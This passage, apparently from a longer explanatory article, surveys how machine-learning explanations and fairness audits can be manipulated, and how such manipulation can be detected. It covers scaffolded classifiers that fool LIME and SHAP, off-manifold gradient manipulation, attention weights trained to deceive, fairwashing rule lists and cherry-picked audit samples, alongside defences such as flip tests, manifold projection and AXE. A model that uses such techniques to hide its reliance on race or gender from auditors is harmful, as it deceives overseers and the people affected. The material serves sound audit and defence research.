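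The rewriting argument that Frye and colleagues make about proxies explains why such a switch is possible. If $x_1 = \Psi(x_2, \dots, x_n)$ gives everyone's sex exactly, the formula can replace that input in any model $f$:

$$\tilde f(x_2, \dots, x_n) = f\big(\Psi(x_2, \dots, x_n),\, x_2, \dots, x_n\big)$$

This substitution can only be approximate in the Adult dataset, because no feature indicates a single person's sex as reliably as "husband" and "wife" do for married people.

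The usual Shapley calculation creates female husbands, a combination that lies off the data manifold, the set of those that occur in real data. The on-manifold variant from Frye and colleagues avoids such combinations, which changes how much credit each feature gets. Suppose everyone is married, half of them are men, and a model uses only relationship, giving husbands 0.7 and wives 0.3. The average score is 0.5. For a woman, the usual calculation still draws the relationship entry at random when only her sex is known, so the expected score stays at 0.5. Sex gets zero and relationship gets −0.2. In the on-manifold version, knowing that she is a woman implies "wife" and lowers the expected score to 0.3. Knowing her relationship entry does the same, so the two features split the credit and get −0.1 each.

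In their experiment, the retrained model agreed with the original for 98.5% of people. The ordinary Shapley value for sex dropped to zero, while the on-manifold values were similar for both models. That similarity is useful to an auditor who worries about proxies, but it does not show that the retrained model still used the sex column, since on-manifold values give credit to sex even when a model never uses it. Frye and colleagues attribute the 2020 result for SHAP to the same weakness in ordinary Shapley values, but they did not test the 2020 networks. The two Faculty papers share three authors, the same penalty and nearly identical agreement rates, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than two.

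### The flip test

A simple test would largely settle the question. It would switch the sensitive feature in every record, leave the rest unchanged, and count how many predictions change for each retrained network from the 2020 study and for the original network. The two counts should be similar if retraining only flattened the slopes, but the retrained network's count should be close to zero if it stopped using the feature, whatever the original's count. It would help to record the change in score as well, since a drop from 0.45 to 0.30 doesn't change a decision with a cut-off of 0.5. Results for each depth should be separate, because a network with no hidden layers can flatten its slope only by using the feature less.

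Dimanov and colleagues report no such count, and as of December 2026 nobody appears to have published an exact re-run of their experiment. Later papers mostly cite it without repeating it. For example, *The Unseen Hand* (Khan and Khan, 2026) lists it among earlier attacks, but its own experiments shuffle a model's outputs instead of retraining the model.

Switching only one column has a drawback, as it turns a husband into a female husband, and a network's behaviour on such a record may be erratic. *Fairness Invariants* (2026) therefore changes "husband" to "wife" along with sex. The two versions of the test measure different things, so it is worth running both:

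| What the model uses | Switch sex only | Switch sex and "husband"/"wife" |
|---|---|---|
| Sex itself | Predictions change | Predictions usually change |
| Only relationship, as a proxy | No change | Predictions change |
| Neither | No change | No change |

A model that passes both versions can still be unfair. *Belief-Sim* (2026), which swaps demographic details in language model inputs, cautions that a low rate of changed answers does not guarantee fairness, because a model may pick up group differences through other correlated information. For the 2020 networks, though, the relevant column of the table is the first, which takes only two predictions per person to fill in.

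## What other ways of manipulating explanations exist, and can they be detected?

Training determines how a network behaves on realistic inputs but leaves its behaviour on other inputs largely unconstrained. Most of the attacks below exploit this. Some leave the model's reliance on the sensitive feature completely intact. Dimanov and colleagues did not show that this was true of their networks.

### Slopes that the data leave open

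Anders and colleagues give the general reason explanations can be manipulated. If a model has $D$ inputs but real records vary in only $d$ independent directions, the records lie on a $d$-dimensional surface within the larger space, called the data manifold. The model's slopes along this surface depend on how its predictions change from one realistic record to the next. Directions off the surface lead to records that never occur, so a developer can choose the slopes in those directions freely without changing any real prediction.

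Their theorem covers any classifier $g$ with bounded slopes and any target explanation $h$. There is always a second classifier $\tilde g$ that gives the same output as $g$ everywhere on the manifold, and whose gradient explanation satisfies

$$\frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D}\big(\nabla_i \tilde g(x) - h_i(x)\big)^2 \le \frac{d}{D}$$

for every $x$ on the manifold. The hard part of the proof is showing that such a function exists. The bound itself is simple. Rescale all the scores to lie between −0.5 and 0.5. The $D-d$ free slopes can match the target exactly, and each of the $d$ fixed slopes misses it by at most 1, so the average squared error is at most $d/D$. Anders and colleagues prove the same bound for gradient times input, but not for integrated gradients.

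The theorem assumes that $d$ is much smaller than $D$, which is plausible for images. A picture of a handwritten digit has 784 pixels, and Anders and colleagues treat such pictures as varying in 30 directions, which gives a bound of about 0.04. Adult has only 14 inputs. If its records varied in seven directions, the bound would be 0.5, which is a weak guarantee when the worst possible error is 1.

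Gender is an exception, even in a small table. Nobody's record has a gender value between 0 and 1, so the slope along gender always points off the manifold. Any model the bank might use therefore has a counterpart with the same predictions and a gender slope of zero for everyone, such as the cubic curve in the loan example. The theorem proves that these models exist, but it doesn't guarantee that a hundred steps of retraining will find one.

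### Hiding gender behind a tax column

Anders and colleagues extend their toy lender, whose model puts a weight of 0.9 on gender and 0.1 on income. The bank adds a third input, taxes paid, which is always 0.4 times income. Since $0.4 \times \text{income} - \text{taxes}$ is zero for every applicant, the bank can add any multiple of it to the score. Adding 1,000 times this amount gives

$$0.9\,\text{gender} + 400.1\,\text{income} - 1000\,\text{taxes}$$

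For an applicant with an income of 0.5, on a scale where the highest income is 1, and taxes of 0.2, the two financial terms are 200.05 and −200. They add up to 0.05, the same amount income contributed before. Every prediction stays the same, but gender's share of the total weight falls from 90% to 0.06%.

Here the model's reliance on gender provably hasn't changed. With men coded as 1 and women as −1, switching an applicant's gender moves the raw score by 1.8 in both versions, so a flip test would expose the bank. An auditor might also wonder why the model uses two columns that contain the same information.

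Anders and colleagues manipulate a neural network's explanations by retraining it with a two-term loss. One term penalises any difference between the new and old outputs, which the 2020 study's loss did not do, and the other penalises any difference between the explanation and a chosen target. With a picture of the number 42 as the target, the retrained image classifiers produced explanations that closely resembled it. A single network could fool three explanation methods, namely the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients. Accuracy fell by less than a quarter of a percentage point on two datasets and by up to 0.9 points on CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs.

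To counter this, Anders and colleagues project each explanation onto the manifold, which removes the part that points towards unrealistic records. In the lending example, the honest and the manipulated weights both become roughly 0.90 for gender, 0.09 for income and 0.03 for taxes. On images, projection made the explanations of the original and manipulated networks look alike again. They also trained networks to manipulate the projected explanations, which were considerably harder to change than unprojected ones.

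Projection requires estimating the manifold, which can take a lot of computation. For simple images, Anders and colleagues fitted a flat surface through each image's nearest neighbours. CIFAR10 images were too far apart for this, so the team trained another kind of network to learn the surface, which took about 48 hours on four graphics processors.

Projection can also hide a model's reliance on categorical features. If the auditor treats gender as strictly 0 or 1, the gender slope points off the manifold, so projection removes it even for an openly discriminatory model. The lending example avoids this only because it treats gender as one of the directions in which records can vary.

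### Scaffolded classifiers

LIME and the standard version of SHAP query the model on artificial records. Slack and colleagues exploit this with a scaffolded classifier, which makes biased predictions on realistic inputs and harmless ones on artificial inputs. It has three parts: a biased model $f$, a harmless model $\psi$ and a detector that decides which of them to use:

$$e(x) = \begin{cases} f(x) & \text{if } x \text{ looks like a real record}\\ \psi(x) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

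They built the detector by altering real records the way LIME or SHAP does and training an ordinary classifier to tell the altered records from the originals, which is often easy. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2024), in *Why You Should Not Trust Interpretations in Machine Learning*, suggest that LIME's altered copies can be recognized partly by their impossible values, such as an age that is not a whole number.

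The biased models were as biased as possible because they used only race or gender. The harmless models used one decoy feature unrelated to the sensitive one or, for the German credit data, an existing loan feature. The table covers people whose records Slack and colleagues held back from training.

| Dataset and sensitive feature | Sensitive feature lost first place under LIME | Lost first place under SHAP | Biased decisions preserved by the SHAP version |
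|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, race | 100% | 84% | 91% |
| Communities and Crime, race | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| German credit, gender | 91% | 85% | 80% |

The models built to fool LIME preserved every biased decision. This demonstrates concealment much more strongly than the retraining study does, because the hidden feature alone determined the decisions about real people. SHAP was harder to fool. When Slack and colleagues used two decoy features on COMPAS, race dropped from first place in SHAP's ranking of features for only 67% of people.

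A scaffold built for LIME did not work against SHAP, and scaffolds built for SHAP had mixed success against LIME. This is because a scaffold has to detect the artificial records that each method generates. In the 2020 study, however, one penalty on slopes lowered gender's rank under all six methods. This is partly because most of those methods use slopes, whereas Slack and colleagues tested a version of SHAP that doesn't. The difference also fits the suspicion that retraining partly removed the networks' reliance on gender, since a feature that matters less tends to score lower under any reasonable method.

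A flip test can fail against a scaffold. Switching someone's race also creates an artificial record, and if the detector recognises it as artificial, the auditor will see the harmless model's answer.

### Combining LIME and SHAP

The weak transfer suggests using both methods at once as a defence. In *SHLIME*, Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025) repeated the COMPAS experiment with nearly identical results, then multiplied each feature's LIME score by its SHAP score. They tested this combined method against detectors with different F1 scores, where 1 is a perfect detector. It identified race more than 80% of the time until the detector's F1 score reached about 0.75, after which the rate fell gradually. LIME alone fails abruptly once the detector is good enough, while SHAP alone starts to fail with much worse detectors.

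These tests used detectors built for LIME or for SHAP. An informed attacker would build a detector aimed at the combination, which Chauhan and colleagues leave to future work. Multiplying the two scores is also questionable, because the product is zero if either method gives race a score of exactly zero. In an example from Slack and colleagues, the scaffold changed race's LIME score from −0.42 to 0.0. Chauhan and colleagues justify multiplying partly by saying that SHAP values lie between 0 and 1, but SHAP values can be negative.

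### Checking explanations on real records only

AXE takes a different approach. Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, designed it to score an explanation without creating any artificial records. (A Rashomon set is a group of models that make similar predictions.) It works as follows:

1. For one person, take the $n$ features that the explanation ranks highest.
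2. Find the $k$ people in the data who are most similar to that person on those features alone.
3. Use the model's decisions about these neighbours to guess its decision about the person.
4. Repeat for everyone, with each person's own explanation. The score is the share of correct guesses.

Suppose a model's decisions depend only on race. If the explanation lists race, the neighbours have the same race and therefore the same decision, so the guess is right. If it lists a decoy instead, the neighbours' races vary and the guess is often wrong. The scaffold can't interfere, because its harmless model should never run on real records, and every record here is real.

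Rawal and colleagues rebuilt the scaffolded classifiers on the same three datasets, ten cases in all. In every case, AXE gave the correct explanation a score of at least 0.955 and the decoys at most 0.765. On German credit, the decoys scored 0.68 and 0.69, about the same as always guessing the decision for men, who make up 69% of the applicants.

They compared AXE with two older checks. One alters the features an explanation ranks highest, which should change the output a lot, and it failed in three of the ten cases. The other alters the lowest-ranked features, which should change the output little, and it failed in seven. Together they were wrong half the time, because altering a record triggers the scaffold's harmless behaviour.

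AXE's perfect result comes from a narrow test. Rawal and colleagues wrote the competing explanations by hand, each giving all the importance to one feature, so an auditor using AXE this way must already suspect that the model uses race and include it as a candidate. They also tested only scaffolded classifiers, not networks retrained with a slope penalty. In the 2020 networks, gender was one moderately important feature among many, so leaving it out of an explanation might barely change the AXE score.

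AXE also can't show that a model uses the sex column rather than a proxy for it. In the earlier example where everyone is married and the model uses only the relationship entry, an explanation that names sex gets the same perfect AXE score as one that names relationship. On-manifold Shapley values have the same limitation.

### Attacks on other kinds of explanation

Heo, Joo and Moon retrained image classifiers so that the highlighted pixels moved elsewhere in each picture, with what Anders and colleagues call a very mild drop in accuracy. People sometimes treat a language model's attention weights, which determine how strongly the network draws on each word, as explanations. In *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019) trained models to put very little attention on chosen words, such as gendered ones, while still relying on them.

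Partial dependence plots are vulnerable because they average over everyone, including unrealistic combinations. Xin and colleagues adapted the scaffold to these plots. Suppose an insurer's model predicts 0.20 claims a year for 80-year-old drivers, and the insurer wants the plot to show 0.12. Setting everyone's age to 80 produces some absurd records, such as an 80-year-old who got a licence at 18 and has held it for two years. If 60% of the records are unrealistic, the realistic 40% contribute $0.4 \times 0.20 = 0.08$ to the average, so the model must return

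$$\frac{0.12 - 0.08}{0.6} \approx 0.07$$

for the others. The plot looks flat, but real 80-year-olds get the same predictions as before. The method needs features that are related to one another, though weak relationships are enough. In a simulation where every pair of features had a correlation of only 0.3, the manipulated model kept 92% of the original predictions.

Xin and colleagues recommend drawing a curve for each person as well as the average. In their COMPAS example, showing all the curves exposed the attack, but showing just the 10th and 90th percentiles revealed much less. They warn that a more careful attacker might make the curves look less odd.

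A company can also leave its model unchanged and present a different one as the explanation. *Fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues, 2019) searched for short lists of if-then rules that imitate a complicated model but treat groups more equally. On the Adult dataset, the best list agreed with 90.8% of the original model's decisions and had a demographic parity difference of 0.058, compared with 0.13 for the original. Gender fell from second place to last in an importance ranking.

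An agreement rate of 90.8% leaves plenty of room for this. If a third of the people are women, giving the favourable prediction to another 7.2% of women narrows the gap by 7.2 percentage points and changes only 2.4% of all decisions. An auditor who can query the original model can measure its gap directly, but a customer who sees only the rules can't. Aïvodji and colleagues also considered women who had received an unfavourable decision and whose neighbours in the data showed a clear gender gap. For each of these women, they found a rule list that reached the same decision and had no measured unfairness among her neighbours.

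In the identity re-association attacks of Khan and Khan, the attacker sorts people by score and repeatedly swaps neighbouring people from different groups with some probability, leaving the scores in place. On a diabetes dataset, this cut the demographic parity difference from 0.47 to −0.01, and gender's SHAP value fell to about zero. But the average gap in error rates widened from 0.03 to −0.26, so an auditor who checked a second fairness metric would have noticed a problem. If the swapped scores determine what happens to people, the attack does close the gap in outcomes, but by giving individuals the wrong scores. If they appear only in the audit file, the auditor can rerun the model on a few people and compare the scores.

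### Choosing whom the auditor sees

An auditor who distrusts explanations can compare groups' approval rates directly, but the company often chooses which records to hand over. In *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness*, Lafargue, Monteiro and colleagues (2025) studied how far a company could exploit this. They divided the lower group approval rate by the higher one, a ratio that regulators often want to be at least 0.8. In their scenario, a supervisory authority holds the full data and runs seven statistical tests to check whether the company's sample is representative.

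Lafargue and colleagues took the role of the dishonest company. They altered or reweighted the data to look fairer, drew 100 samples from each altered version, and kept the fairest sample that passed all seven tests. The table gives the best result from any of their methods on five of their seven datasets.

| Dataset | True ratio | Best undetected ratio, 10% sample | Best undetected ratio, 20% sample |
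|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| Income | 0.67 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| Travel time to work | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Bank account fraud | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Public health coverage | 0.32 | 0.35 | No improvement |

Cheating was easiest when the true ratio was already close to 0.8 or when favourable outcomes were rare. In the bank fraud data, only about 1% of outcomes are positive, so a 10% sample (2,000 people) has about 20 positive cases. Swapping a few of them changes the ratio a lot.

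Lafargue and colleagues advise auditors to limit the company's freedom in choosing the sample and to combine several kinds of test, since samples that passed one kind often failed another. They consider a larger sample the most effective protection. Doubling the sample size cut the highest ratio a company could reach undetected on the Adult dataset from 0.54 to 0.42, but on the bank fraud data a company with a true ratio of 0.35 could still reach 0.80.
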